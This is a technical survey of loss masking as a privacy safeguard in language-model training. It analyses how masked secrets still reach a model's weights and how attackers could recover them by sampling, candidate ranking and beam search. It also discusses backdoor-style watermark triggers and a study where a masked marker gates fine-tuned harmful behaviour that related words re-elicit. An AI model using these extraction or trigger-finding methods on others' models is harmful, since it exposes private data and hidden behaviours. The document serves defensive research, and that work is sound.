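# Robustness of loss masking against probing and extraction

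## What loss masking is and what would count as recovering a masked token

Loss masking trains a language model on a text while switching off the training signal for chosen parts of it. The model reads those parts and can use them to predict what comes after, but the training never directly rewards it for producing them. Developers mostly use loss masking for engineering reasons, such as teaching a chatbot to answer questions without also teaching it to write them. Some researchers have also proposed it as a safeguard when training on personal data, copyrighted passages and dangerous subject matter.

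Using loss masking to protect text depends on nobody being able to recover that text from the trained model. Very little research has tested this. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, masked an invented email signature, found that the trained model never generated it, and left robustness against probing to future work. They compared the method to a cryptosystem, which nobody should trust until many cryptographers have tried to break it.

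### The masked loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, the model processes a real text $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, and the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The training program adds up these losses and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to reduce the total.

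Loss masking puts a switch $m_t$ on each term of the sum:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

A token is a target if $m_t = 1$, meaning that its loss counts, and a masked token if $m_t = 0$. The value of $m_t$ affects only the loss term for predicting $x_t$. Every later term still includes $x_t$ as context, even if $x_t$ is masked.

Take the sentence "Call Ana at 4417 before noon", treat each word as one token, and suppose the developer wants to protect the number.

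| What the model reads | Next token | $m_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | Call | 1 |
| Call | Ana | 1 |
| Call Ana | at | 1 |
| Call Ana at | 4417 | 0 |
| Call Ana at 4417 | before | 1 |
| Call Ana at 4417 before | noon | 1 |

The row for 4417 adds nothing to the loss, so no term rewards the model for giving 4417 a higher probability after "Call Ana at". But the number is part of the input in the last two rows, which do count toward the loss. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about chat training, where the loss excludes the input positions but their content still affects the weight updates. The main theoretical question about loss masking is how much of the number can get into the weights this way.

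Kosireddy and Lucas implement loss masking with a list of ones, one for each token in the text. They find the characters they want to protect and set the entries for the matching tokens to zero. They then multiply each token's loss by its entry before summing. A phone number usually takes up several tokens, and the mask has to cover all of them. If it covers only the first two digits, the model is still trained to predict the rest.

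The word "mask" causes some confusion. The machine-learning writer Raschka warns that a loss mask neither removes the prompt from the model's input nor blocks attention to it (attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens). In BERT-style models, "masking" means nearly the opposite, because the training program hides a word and the model has to guess it. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) protects identifying words in such a model by never masking them in the BERT sense, so that they serve only as context. Loss masking uses the same idea, since it also keeps tokens as context without training the model to predict them.

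### Four uses

Loss masking is by far most commonly used in instruction tuning, which turns a model that merely continues text into one that responds to requests. The training data consists of prompts paired with good responses, and the developer masks the prompts. Kosireddy and Lucas trace the method to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's model family, where it appears without explanation. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as part of instruction tuning, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a chat model whose loss covers only the assistant's turns. Developers mask prompts for the sake of model quality. Huerta-Enochian (2024) varied the weight on prompt tokens to see how it changed task performance, and found no measurable effect for datasets with medium or long responses. But prompts can also contain private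 material. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied patients' names that appear in the inputs and never in the targets. A developer may therefore be relying on a mask for privacy without having chosen it for that purpose.

A developer can also mask particular secrets. Besides the email signature, Kosireddy and Lucas masked the trigger of a backdoor watermark, a phrase that makes the model print an ownership notice. The model must learn to print the notice when somebody types the trigger, but it should not output the trigger unprompted. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly masks an invented marker token so that the model learns to condition on the marker and not to emit it.

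The third use has no secret token. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, mask a pseudo-random fraction of all tokens, for example one in four, to stop the model from copying long passages word for word. The model has to guess each masked token, and one wrong guess makes its output diverge from the passage. In their toy calculation, a model that gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999 reproduces a 256-token passage about 77% of the time. If a third of the tokens were masked and the model guessed each of those correctly with probability 0.95, the figure would drop to about 1%. Individual masked tokens are easy to guess in this example, which is acceptable because the masking is meant to protect the passage as a whole.

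Finally, a developer can mask a whole subject area. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) masked the tokens in a pretraining corpus that a classifier marked as medical, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) did much the same with toxic text, but they hope the model will come to understand the masked material so that it can recognize toxic text. Rathi and Radford want the model to be as bad at medicine as possible, so they count any understanding it gains despite the masking as a leak.

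### Masking, removal and deletion

A developer could handle Ana's number in three ways: masking, token removal or deletion. Token removal replaces the number with a placeholder in the input and drops the loss at that position, so the model reads "Call Ana at [hidden] before noon". Deletion removes the whole document. Only masking lets the number enter the computation, so with the other two methods this copy of it can't leave a trace in the weights.

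Rathi and Radford describe a tradeoff between masking and removing tokens. Masking gives the model coherent context for the tokens it must predict, but might allow it to build internal representations of the masked ones. Removal prevents this but damages the context. Deletion loses even more, because it also discards harmless text along with the harmful. Kosireddy and Lucas note that dropping every private email would shrink the dataset and lose the rest of each email's content. Wang and colleagues argue that a model with no exposure to toxic text is poorly equipped to respond to it.

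Removal is also a better starting point for proofs. In *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) combine redaction with randomized training and derive a guarantee for the confidential segments. Hans and colleagues say their masked loss "comes with no guarantees".

Masking and removal both require somebody to find every copy of a value. A mask applies to one occurrence, so if a second email quotes Ana's number and the labelling misses it, the number is a normal training target there and the model may learn it. Hans and colleagues address a version of this problem, in which near-duplicate passages get different masks, by computing the mask from the preceding few tokens so that the same passage always gets the same mask. Anyone testing a mask has to rule out stray copies first, because otherwise a successful attack may only show that the labelling missed one.

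### What an attacker might achieve

The most obvious way to recover a masked value is to get the model to produce it, as when an attacker types "Call Ana at" and the model continues with 4417. This is extraction, the recovery of training text, word for word or nearly so, from a trained model. Szep and colleagues define this strictly. Let $c$ be the text that came before the value in the training data, and let $s$ be the value, $N$ tokens long. Then $s$ is extractable if the model gives it a higher probability after $c$ than any other string of $N$ tokens. Others are more lenient. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) count a training question as extracted when the output matches it except for minor changes of wording, measured by edit distance.

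An attacker may also succeed by confirming a guess. There are only 10,000 four-digit codes, and a patient's diagnosis may come from a list of a few dozen. In candidate ranking, the attacker uses the model's probabilities to score each entry on such a list and see whether the true one stands out. This can work where extraction fails. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a code can rank first among all the candidates even if the model doesn't write it when picking the most likely token at each step.

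Membership inference is a related attack that decides whether a given text was in the training data. Hans and colleagues found that it still worked on their masked models, which did not surprise them because most tokens in each document remained targets. A positive result shows that the model trained on the document, but it is not evidence that the model learned the masked tokens in particular. To test that, the attacker would have to compare texts that differ only at the masked position, such as Ana's sentence with 4417 and the same sentence with 4418.

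The third kind of success is regaining a capability, which matters when the mask covers a subject area such as medicine. The attacker wants a model that can answer medical questions again, rather than a particular string, and tries to get it with a small amount of further training. Success depends on how much training this takes. If the masked model regains the capability with far less training than a model that never read any medical text would need, masking left something useful in the model.

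These successes mean little until they are compared with the chance level, which is the success rate of an attacker who knows everything except what the masked values put into the weights. The chance level is 1 in 10,000 for a single guess at a random four-digit code, but it can be far higher for a name in a real document, where it has to be measured. In one of Szep and colleagues' datasets, a model completed 3,402 names correctly before it had trained on the records and 3,601 after. The signature in Kosireddy and Lucas's test belongs to a "Blizzard T. Husky" of Michigan Technological University, whose address is blizzardThusky@mtu.edu, and a person who knew the name and the university could come close to guessing that address unaided.

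### What an attacker can reach

How far an attacker gets also depends on the access they have to the model. Five levels matter here:

- Text output only. The attacker sends prompts and reads the replies, like any customer. Szep and colleagues assume this, though they also let the attacker know part of the training data, such as anonymized health records with the names taken out.
- Token probabilities. The interface also returns the model's probabilities, so the attacker can rank candidates directly and does not have to wait for one to turn up.
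- Weights. The attacker has the model file, can compute the probability of any string, and can examine activations, the intermediate values inside the model as it processes a text.
- The ability to fine-tune. The attacker can train the model further. Anyone with the weights can do this, and some companies sell it as a service without releasing the weights.
- The ability to contribute training data. The attacker gets examples into the dataset before training starts. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker does this through a crowdsourcing scheme and afterwards sees only text, yet fifty planted examples raised near-verbatim extraction to as much as 3.7 times its normal rate. Their main experiments put no mask on the instructions under attack, so that figure does not carry over to masked text.

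An attacker who holds the weights has all the access of a text-only customer and much more. Contributing training data is a separate advantage, and an attacker who contributed data may still have very weak access to the model later.

The usual test of a mask is to prompt the model, sample text and search it for the protected value. Kosireddy and Lucas drew 100 samples per prompt and found the signature in none of them. This is evidence about only one kind of success, producing the value, and only for the prompts they tried and the lowest level of access. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude more generally that a low extraction rate under one protocol does not establish low risk under another.

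Suppose that, despite the mask, training raised the probability of 4417 after "Call Ana at" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. A tester who drew 100 samples would have about a 61% chance of never seeing 4417, and might report that the mask had worked. An attacker who could read the probabilities would see that 4417 was about fifty times as likely as a typical alternative.

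## What a loss mask blocks and what it leaves in the weights

A masked token influences the weights mainly as context for later targets, and its effect depends on how training uses that context.

### The signal that the mask removes

At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Write $z_v$ for the score of token $v$ and $p_v$ for its probability. The gradient, which tells the training program how a small change in each score would change the loss, is

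$$\frac{\partial (m_t \ell_t)}{\partial z_v} = m_t\,\big(p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = x_t]\big)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss for predicting $x_t$ and the bracketed indicator equals 1 for the true next token and 0 for all others. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient. Suppose the model gives 4417 a probability of 0.0001 after "Call Ana at". Without a mask, the gradient on the score of 4417 is −0.9999, so the update raises it and slightly lowers every other score. With the mask, all of these gradients are zero.

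Unless the number appears elsewhere in the training data, it is a wrong answer at every position counted in the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to its score there is $p_v$, a small positive number, so gradient descent pushes the score down.

### The route through later tokens

Each position has a hidden state, a list of numbers that starts as the token's input embedding (its row in a lookup table) and changes from layer to layer. Attention compares a position's query with the key of each earlier token, which determines how much of that token's value the position receives. When the model predicts "noon", it uses the key and value of 4417. The training program then works backwards from the loss on "noon" and computes a gradient for everything used in the prediction.

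Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, a method for choosing which response tokens to train on, write a token's whole contribution as the gradient of its own loss plus a sum over the later tokens. With the mask's switches added, their formula becomes

$$m_t \nabla_\theta \ell_t + \sum_{k > t} m_k \nabla_\theta \ell_{t \to k}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\ell_{t \to k}$ marks the part of token $k$'s loss gradient that passes back through position $t$. Setting $m_t = 0$ deletes the first term and leaves the sum as it was.

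For the matrix $W_V$ that produces the values, they approximate each term of the sum by

$$\nabla_{W_V} \ell_{t \to k} \approx \alpha_{t \to k}\,(\delta_k \otimes h_t)$$

Here $\alpha_{t \to k}$ is the attention that position $k$ pays to the masked token, $\delta_k$ is the error signal at position $k$, and $h_t$ is the masked token's hidden state. The trace is larger when a later prediction depends heavily on the masked token, and it shrinks once the model predicts the later text well. The approximation leaves out the gradient's effect on how much attention the masked token gets. Liu and colleagues argue that this effect is small when attention is concentrated on a few tokens.

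The model predicts "before", the token right after the secret, from the hidden state at 4417's own position, so it can use the secret there without attention. The last token of a masked span therefore gets a gradient directly from the loss on the word that follows it, as well as through attention. Wang and colleagues describe the hidden state of a masked token as optimized only through attention, to help predict later harmless tokens. That is accurate for the earlier tokens in the span, because the token after each of them is masked too.

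The gradient reaches the input embedding as well. *Context Staircase* (2026), a theoretical paper on how embeddings develop early in training, derives the update. In simplified form, the value path moves the embedding of 4417 in the direction

$$a\, W_{OV}^{\top} W_U^{\top}\, e_{\text{before}}$$

where $a$ is the attention on 4417, $W_{OV}$ carries a token's content through the attention layer, $W_U$ turns hidden states into scores, and $e_{\text{before}}$ picks out the word "before". The embedding shifts so that reading 4417 makes "before" more likely. Over a whole dataset it comes to reflect the mix of words that follow the token, which the paper calls its label signature. A number that occurs in a single record has a signature made up of that record's continuation.

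With the loss masked on 4417, the model is trained to predict "before" after 4417, but not to predict 4417 after "at". This difference is the best reason to expect masking to work against ordinary prompting. An attacker may still be able to recover the number by trying candidates and checking which one best predicts the later text.

Gradients from later predictions can build substantial internal features. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) split the gradient at a position into three parts: a direct part, from predicting the next token there; a pre-cached part, from later predictions through attention; and a shared part, which arises elsewhere but affects the position because all positions use the same weights. They trained a model on transcripts of the board game Othello and examined how it represented squares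 that had no bearing on the next legal move. For these squares, the 95% confidence interval for the direct part's influence included zero (−4.69 to 2.74), while the intervals for the pre-cached part (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared part (2.93 to 9.91) excluded it. They masked no losses, but their result shows that a position can acquire features that its own prediction has no use for.

They also tried blocking the pre-cached part by stopping gradients at the keys and values of earlier tokens, a form of "myopic training" taken from *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024). This would not keep a masked secret out of the weights. The later position still uses the secret's key and value to make its prediction, so the gradients for its query weights and for the layers after attention still depend on the secret. In the 2024 paper's version, the later loss also updates the weights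 that produce the masked token's key and value. To keep a value out of the weights entirely, the developer has to prevent predictions that count toward the loss from using it at all.

### When the protection is complete

Suppose that no counted loss term anywhere in the training data has the value as its target or in its context. Run the training twice from the same starting weights, with the same data order and the same random numbers, once with 4417 in the masked slot and once with 4418. At the first step every counted term is identical in the two runs, because none of them involves the slot. The gradients are then identical, and so are the weights after the update. The same reasoning applies to the second step and to every step after it, so the two runs end with exactly the same model:

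$$\theta_n(4417) = \theta_n(4418) \quad \text{for every step } n$$

The choice of optimizer makes no difference, since the optimizer works only from the weights and gradients. Write $s$ for the secret and $R$ for everything else in the training data. The final weights then carry no information about $s$ beyond what $R$ already gives:

$$P(s \mid \theta, R) = P(s \mid R)$$

An attacker who has the weights, reads every activation and fine-tunes the model for as long as they like can't do better than the chance level, because the weights contain nothing to extract. This depends on the training run having met the condition, so the run needs checking against that condition, and there is no need to test the model against a list of attacks.

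The condition covers the whole training pipeline. The two values must take up the same number of tokens, or the rest of the training window shifts. If the developer built the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) from the same documents, a frequently repeated secret might have its own vocabulary entry. If a classifier selects what to mask, the value must not affect whether the neighbouring words are masked.

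### One record in two orders

Whether Ana's record meets the condition depends on its word order. The table lists the predictions in two versions of the record, again treating each word as one token.

| "Call Ana at 4417 before noon" | Reads 4417? | "Before noon call Ana at 4417" | Reads 4417? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | no | Before | no |
| Ana | no | noon | no |
| at | no | call | no |
| 4417 (masked) | does not count | Ana | no |
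| before | yes | at | no |
| noon | yes | 4417 (masked) | does not count |

When the number comes at the end, none of the five counted predictions uses it as input. If the training text ends there and contains no other copy of the number, the developer could replace it with any other one-token number and get the same model.

When the number is in the middle, the model uses it as context for predicting two later words, "before" and "noon". The update for "before" changes weights used for every number, so the model also becomes more likely to continue with "before" after 4418. This general change doesn't help an attacker. The change specific to 4417 is partly in its embedding and partly in how the other weights respond to its hidden state. The update for "noon" probably adds less, because "before" is already a good clue and the model may attend little to the number.

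The embedding alone could reveal the number to an attacker who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning. If the developer trained the input embeddings, and the model keeps a separate table for its output, then only the rows for tokens used as input to a prediction counted in the loss receive a gradient. If 4417 were a single token, its row would change, while the row for 4418 would stay the same apart from any uniform shrinking that the optimizer applies to all rows. Real tokenizers make this harder to exploit because they split most numbers into pieces such as 44 and 17, which appear in many other texts. If the number comes at the end of the record, no counted prediction uses it as input, so this clue disappears as well.

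### How the condition fails in practice

In instruction tuning, targets always follow the masked text, because the response comes after the masked prompt. Targets also follow masked text under the pseudo-random masks of Hans and colleagues, where most of a masked token's neighbours are targets. An email signature is a more favourable case for masking because it normally comes last, so the masked signature in Kosireddy and Lucas's test may have had few or no targets after it. If so, their result is weaker evidence about secrets in the middle of a document.

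Even when a secret comes at the end of a record, training programs commonly add an end-of-text token after it so that the model learns where to stop. If that token is a target, the model predicts it with the secret in context. The same is true of padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length, if the program doesn't mask it. An end-of-text token follows documents of every kind, so the model soon predicts it well and the gradient may be tiny. But if there is even a tiny gradient, the proof no longer holds and the leak has to be measured. The remedy is to mask the end-of-text token in records that end with a secret and let the model learn to stop from other records.

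Packing, which puts several short documents into one training window to save computation, causes a similar problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, the windows hold 8,192 tokens and the synthetic documents average about 590, so about fourteen fit into each window. In a later stage, the team packed 200,000 conversations into 31,402 windows, or about six per window. Unless the program stops attention at document boundaries, the model can attend to secrets in earlier documents when it predicts the targets in a later one. Ana's number does little to help predict unrelated text, so this trace is probably faint too.

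A short attention range doesn't solve the problem in a model with several layers, because one token can attend to the secret and the next can attend to that token. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* expresses the gradient from a later loss to an earlier position as a sum over all chains of positions between them.

Some architectures give masked tokens other ways to affect the weights. The model in *Inoculation Midtraining* combines attention with Mamba layers, which pass a running state from token to token, so cutting attention at a boundary would not isolate later tokens unless that state were also reset. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Such models often have an extra loss term to spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks. If this term includes masked tokens, their values affect the weights even when no tokens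 follow them.

Unmasked copies also break the condition, and searching for the exact string won't find all of them. A colleague may write "forty-four seventeen", or mention that Ana's extension is one higher than Ben's, which is 4416. A developer who masks every occurrence of 4417 may still train the model to produce the same information in another form.

Token boundaries cause subtler errors. If the tokenizer splits "(4417)" into "(", "44" and "17)", a program that masks only tokens wholly inside the number will mask "44" and miss "17)". The model then trains on the last two digits, leaving an attacker 100 codes to try instead of 10,000. The mask can also be off by one position. In "at 4417 before", the model predicts 4417 at the position where it reads "at", so a mask aligned with the input instead of the target would switch off the loss for "before" and leave the secret fully trained.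 *Inoculation Midtraining* correctly zeroed the loss at every position whose target was the protected token.

Some models use the same table for input embeddings and output scores. In these models, the row $e$ for 4417 represents the number when the model reads it and also helps set its score as a possible output. At a position with final hidden state $h$, that score is $h \cdot e$. If training on a later prediction changes the row by $\Delta e$, the score of 4417 changes by $h \cdot \Delta e$ at every position, including after "Call Ana at". This change can be positive or negative. Sharing the table does no harm when the protection is otherwise complete, because then no counted prediction depends on which row the secret used. Otherwise, training on predictions that follow the number can also change how likely the model is to produce it.

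### Measured effects of tokens that were only context

Direct evidence that such tokens shape the weights comes from Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*. They distinguish a token's target role, in which the model learns to predict it, from its context role, in which the model learns to use it. To separate the roles, they write the loss with two copies of the text, a context copy $c$ and a target copy $y$:

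$$L = \sum_{i} -\log p(y_i \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1})$$

Ordinary training uses the same text as context and as targets. Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens with wrong ones in the targets only, the context only, or both. Some replacements were random tokens, and others were plausible words that a small language model had ranked between 10th and 50th for that position. The researchers then measured how much the model's loss rose on clean text it had not trained on.

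Random tokens did more damage than plausible wrong words as targets, but less as context. This reversal appeared in GPT-2-large after training on 9 billion tokens, in SmolLM2 models of several sizes, and in Qwen3 models that had already been pretrained. The researchers' explanation is that a plausible wrong word is easy to predict from the text before it but is not necessarily a reliable guide to the text after it.

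One of their experiments tests the gradient argument almost directly. They made four versions of a training text, with different replacements at the same 102 million positions, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model on each version with the replacements in the context only. The models had identical targets and differed only in the replacement tokens, which they read but never had to predict. If a token affected training only through its own loss, the four models would have been the same. Instead, replacements that better fit the preceding text slightly lowered the loss on clean text when they also fit the following text, and raised it when they did not. They trained only one model per version, with a tenth of the text altered, so the experiment establishes that the weights depend on such tokens but not that anyone could recover a particular one.

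Yuan and colleagues also tested loss masking on the text with plausible wrong words as both inputs and targets, masking the loss at exactly those words. The mask repaired none of the damage, recovering −13% in GPT-2 and −0.3% in SmolLM2. Part of GPT-2's decline may come from having fewer targets, since the mask removed about a tenth of them. They then kept all the losses and instead added a learned flag to the input embedding of each wrong word, which recovered 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2. Flags at random positions recovered nothing in GPT-2, so the benefit there came from marking the wrong words specifically. They conclude that the mask had acted on the wrong role, because the flag helped by giving later predictions information about the inputs.

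*Inoculation Midtraining* compares models trained with and without a loss mask on a single token. The team trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems behave badly when an invented marker is present and normally when it is absent. They masked the marker throughout. Later they fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the marker in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), hoping to confine the bad behaviour to conversations with the marker. The comparison model had the same data, tokenizer and training settings, but the marker was never masked.

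The masked and unmasked models were equally safe before the harmful fine-tuning. Afterward, without the marker in the prompt, the masked model was much safer than the unmasked one. It also kept slightly more of its general ability, and the two models learned harmless writing styles about equally well.

Despite the mask, the marker came to strongly influence the model's behaviour. When the researchers put it back into the system prompt, misbehaviour rose sharply, to about the level of a model never trained on the special documents. They attribute its influence mainly to the harmful fine-tuning, which lasted only about 60 steps. The loss in that stage covered only the assistant's responses, so the marker was only context.

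Related words could also trigger the behaviour. The rate of harmful advice was 0.21 under the plain prompt and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned "quarantine mode". "Quarantine" is an ordinary English word that also appears in the marker's name. "Sandbox" and "simulation" had smaller effects. An attacker may therefore be able to elicit what a model has learned about a masked token without knowing the token.

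The researchers call masking the marker an important design choice but say the reason it matters "remains poorly understood". A model trained without the mask may learn to predict the marker and partly behave as if it were there, though the ablation does not test this. The researchers also cannot clearly explain why related words bring the behaviour back. Their comparison covers safety, style and ability, but does not establish whether the masked model became any more likely to produce the marker.

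## Prompting and searching for masked text

The simplest way to attack a mask is to prompt the model and look for the masked text in its output. Kosireddy and Lucas did this with two short, fully masked texts. Hans and colleagues did it with long passages with only some of the tokens masked, and also used a stronger search.

### A masked signature and a masked trigger

Kosireddy and Lucas fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on emails from the energy company Enron. They kept only emails with a standard sign-off, picked 100 of them at random, and replaced their closings with an invented 59-token signature for Blizzard T. Husky. They trained one model with the signature masked and one without the mask, each for three passes through the data.

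The researchers prompted each model with "Best Regards, Blizzard T. Husky" and, separately, with a single space. For each prompt, they drew 100 samples and counted how many contained the whole signature word for word.

For the watermark, they inserted the trigger "milk represent particular" at a random point in each of 100 emails and added an ownership notice at the end. They masked the trigger but not the notice.

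| Prompt | Text they looked for | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Best Regards, Blizzard T. Husky" | Signature | 100% | 0% |
| A single space | Signature | 47% | 0% |
| A single space | Trigger | 6% | 0% |
| The trigger | Ownership notice | 75% | 89% |

After a single pass through the data, the unmasked model produced the signature 86% of the time when the prompt contained the name and 15% of the time when the prompt was a space. With masking, both rates were 0%. Bad prompts can't explain this drop, since both prompts extracted the signature from the model that had memorized it.

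### What zero in 100 samples rules out

If a model produces a text with probability $q$ per sample, a tester who draws $n$ independent samples sees no copy with probability $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.03$ and $n = 100$, this is about 0.048, so a true rate of 3% would produce a result like Kosireddy and Lucas's about one time in twenty. The usual 95% upper limit on the rate is just under 3%. In general the limit is about $3/n$, so a tester needs about 3,000 samples without a copy to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

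An attacker may be able to draw many more samples than the tester did. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) notes that OpenAI's cheapest paid tier allowed 3,500 requests a minute to GPT-3.5 in September 2024, or about five million a day. If a model produced a secret once in 100,000 samples, an attacker could expect about fifty copies a day at that rate. A tester who drew 100 samples would miss it 99.9% of the time.

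The drop from 100% to 0% is far too large to be luck, but the result for the trigger is weaker. The trigger appeared in six of 100 samples from the unmasked model and none of 100 from the masked model. If the mask made no difference and six of the 200 samples contained the trigger, all six would come from the unmasked model about 1.4% of the time. After one pass through the data, the unmasked model produced the trigger only once, so the masked model's zero at that stage is almost no evidence that the mask had an effect.

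The 3% limit also applies only to the sampling settings that Kosireddy and Lucas used. At each step, their program sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, and among these only from the smallest group that held 95% of the probability. If any token of the signature fell outside that group, the program could not produce the full signature, however many samples they drew.

Counting only complete copies also hides partial leaks. A sample with the correct phone number and email address but one wrong digit in the postcode would count as a failed extraction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the same problem even with a looser criterion that allowed up to five edits. Some outputs were clearly memorized but exceeded the limit because their punctuation and formatting differed. A few others matched a different part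 of the book from the target passage. For a signature, the tester could search separately for the phone number, the street and the email address.

Kosireddy and Lucas tried only two prompts for the signature. More and colleagues tested how much the choice of prompt matters in models trained without masking. They took 100,000 sequences from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, and checked whether a prompt from each sequence made the model continue it exactly. Together, minor changes to the prompt extracted over 20% more text. Combining results from several checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) raised extraction by up to 1.5 times, and combining several kinds of attack doubled it.

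Some of the extra text came from prompts that were worse on average. Longer prompts generally extracted more, but some texts came out only with shorter ones. Deleting random words from a prompt sharply lowered the extraction rate but also recovered a few texts that the intact prompt had missed. These results don't mean that any text can be extracted with enough prompts, as More and colleagues point out. But a tester who finds nothing with one prompt should try others before concluding that the model can't produce the text.

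### Whether the signature could have leaked

The previous section showed that a masked value has no effect on the weights if it is never in the context of a prediction that counts toward the loss. If the signature met this condition, the result of 0% was guaranteed.

The appendix to Kosireddy and Lucas's paper includes the full text of one modified email, which ends with the signature. Kosireddy and Lucas replaced the closing in all 100 emails, so most of them probably end the same way. The exceptions would be any emails with a quoted message below the signature.

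That leaves the padding. Kosireddy and Lucas cut or padded every email to 512 tokens. Their mask, as literally described, keeps the padding in the loss, and they don't say whether their program excluded it some other way.

If the padding did count toward the loss, training somewhat rewarded the model for recognizing the signature, which is a good clue that an email is about to end. But learning that padding follows the signature does little to help the model write it, and the model would still have been very unlikely to produce about fifty more tokens in the right order.

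The signature experiment is therefore a useful check that the mask covered the right tokens, since an error in the masking program would have shown up as copied text. But it is weak evidence about secrets that are followed by ordinary text.

The trigger is a harder case because, in the appendix's example, the model is trained to predict the sender's name and the ownership notice that follow it. The masked model never produced the trigger in 100 attempts, but it printed the notice in 89% of samples when prompted with the trigger, so its weights clearly depend on the trigger.

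The masked model responded to the trigger 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the unmasked model. After one pass, the rates were 33% and 14%. Kosireddy and Lucas suggest that the difference may be an artifact of their settings and small samples, and they leave it for later study.

Because of this response, an attacker can also search by feeding the model phrases and watching for the notice, rather than waiting for the model to write the trigger. If the three trigger words are on a list of 1,000 common words, trying all billion ordered combinations would take about 200 days at five million requests a day. If part of the trigger raised the probability of the notice, the attacker could find the words one at a time in a few thousand attempts. Kosireddy and Lucas mention partial triggers as a subject for future work.

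### Goldfish loss

Hans and colleagues gave the name goldfish loss to their method of masking a pseudo-random fraction of all tokens. On average it masks one token in every $k$, so $k = 4$ masks a quarter of them. The choice depends on a hash, a function $f$ whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The program computes the hash from the $h$ tokens before each position and masks the token there if the result, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is small enough:

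$$m_i = 0 \quad \text{if} \quad f(x_{i-h}, \ldots, x_{i-1}) < \frac{1}{k}$$

If the program instead drew a new random mask each time a passage appeared, the model could learn the whole passage. At $k = 4$, each token in a passage repeated 50 times would be a target about 37 times.

Choosing $h$ involves a tradeoff. With $h = 7$, the model might never learn that "Power" completes "the Los Angeles Department of Water and", because the mask would fall on that word wherever the phrase appeared. Hans and colleagues suggest $h = 13$, since runs of 13 tokens rarely recur by coincidence. With a larger $h$, more tokens at the start of a document have too few tokens before them to compute the hash.

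In their most demanding test, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. With ordinary training, the model reproduced 84 of the articles exactly, and with goldfish loss at $k = 4$ it reproduced none. The goldfish-trained model still retained fragments. The longest sequence of words its output shared with the original, allowing gaps, was about twice as long as for a model that had never seen the articles.

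A more realistic test used a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 20 billion tokens of training text, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that were each repeated 50 times. At $k = 3$ and $k = 4$, the model's overlap with the Wikipedia passages was mostly in the same range as for a model trained without those passages.

If the mask is what prevents copying, the model's output should tend to first differ from the original at masked tokens, and Hans and colleagues found that it does. With the hashed mask at $k = 4$, 81% of first errors fell on a masked token, although only a quarter of the tokens were masked. At $k = 128$, 41% still did, although fewer than 1% of the tokens were masked.

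The method does much less to hide what a passage is about. Hans and colleagues measured similarity of meaning with BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations. The goldfish model scored 75%, compared with 5% for a model that had not trained on the text and 97% for one trained on it normally. They conclude that the goldfish model may leak paraphrases. This matters little if the aim is to prevent exact copying, but a patient's diagnosis is just as private when paraphrased.

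### Searching for the missing tokens

Most of these tests used greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the most likely token at every step. One wrong token in a masked position can then ruin the rest of the output, even if the correct token was almost as likely. An attacker can avoid this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step.

Beam search can use the fact that the tokens after a masked one are often targets. Suppose the correct token at a masked position has probability 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.5. Greedy decoding takes the wrong one. But the model has trained on the next four tokens with the correct token in their context, and after it they might each get a probability of 0.999. After the wrong token they might get 0.3 each. The two continuations then have total probabilities of

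$$0.3 \times 0.999^4 \approx 0.299 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 0.3^4 \approx 0.004$$

A search that keeps both options for four more tokens will choose the correct one.

Hans and colleagues ran a beam search that kept 30 partial texts, and the model trained with $k = 3$ still resisted it. The advantage of beam search over greedy decoding grew with $k$. One plausible reason is that masked tokens are farther apart at larger values of $k$. On average, only two targets separate one masked token from the next at $k = 3$, compared with about thirty at $k = 32$, so at $k = 3$ there is little text for checking one guess before the next.

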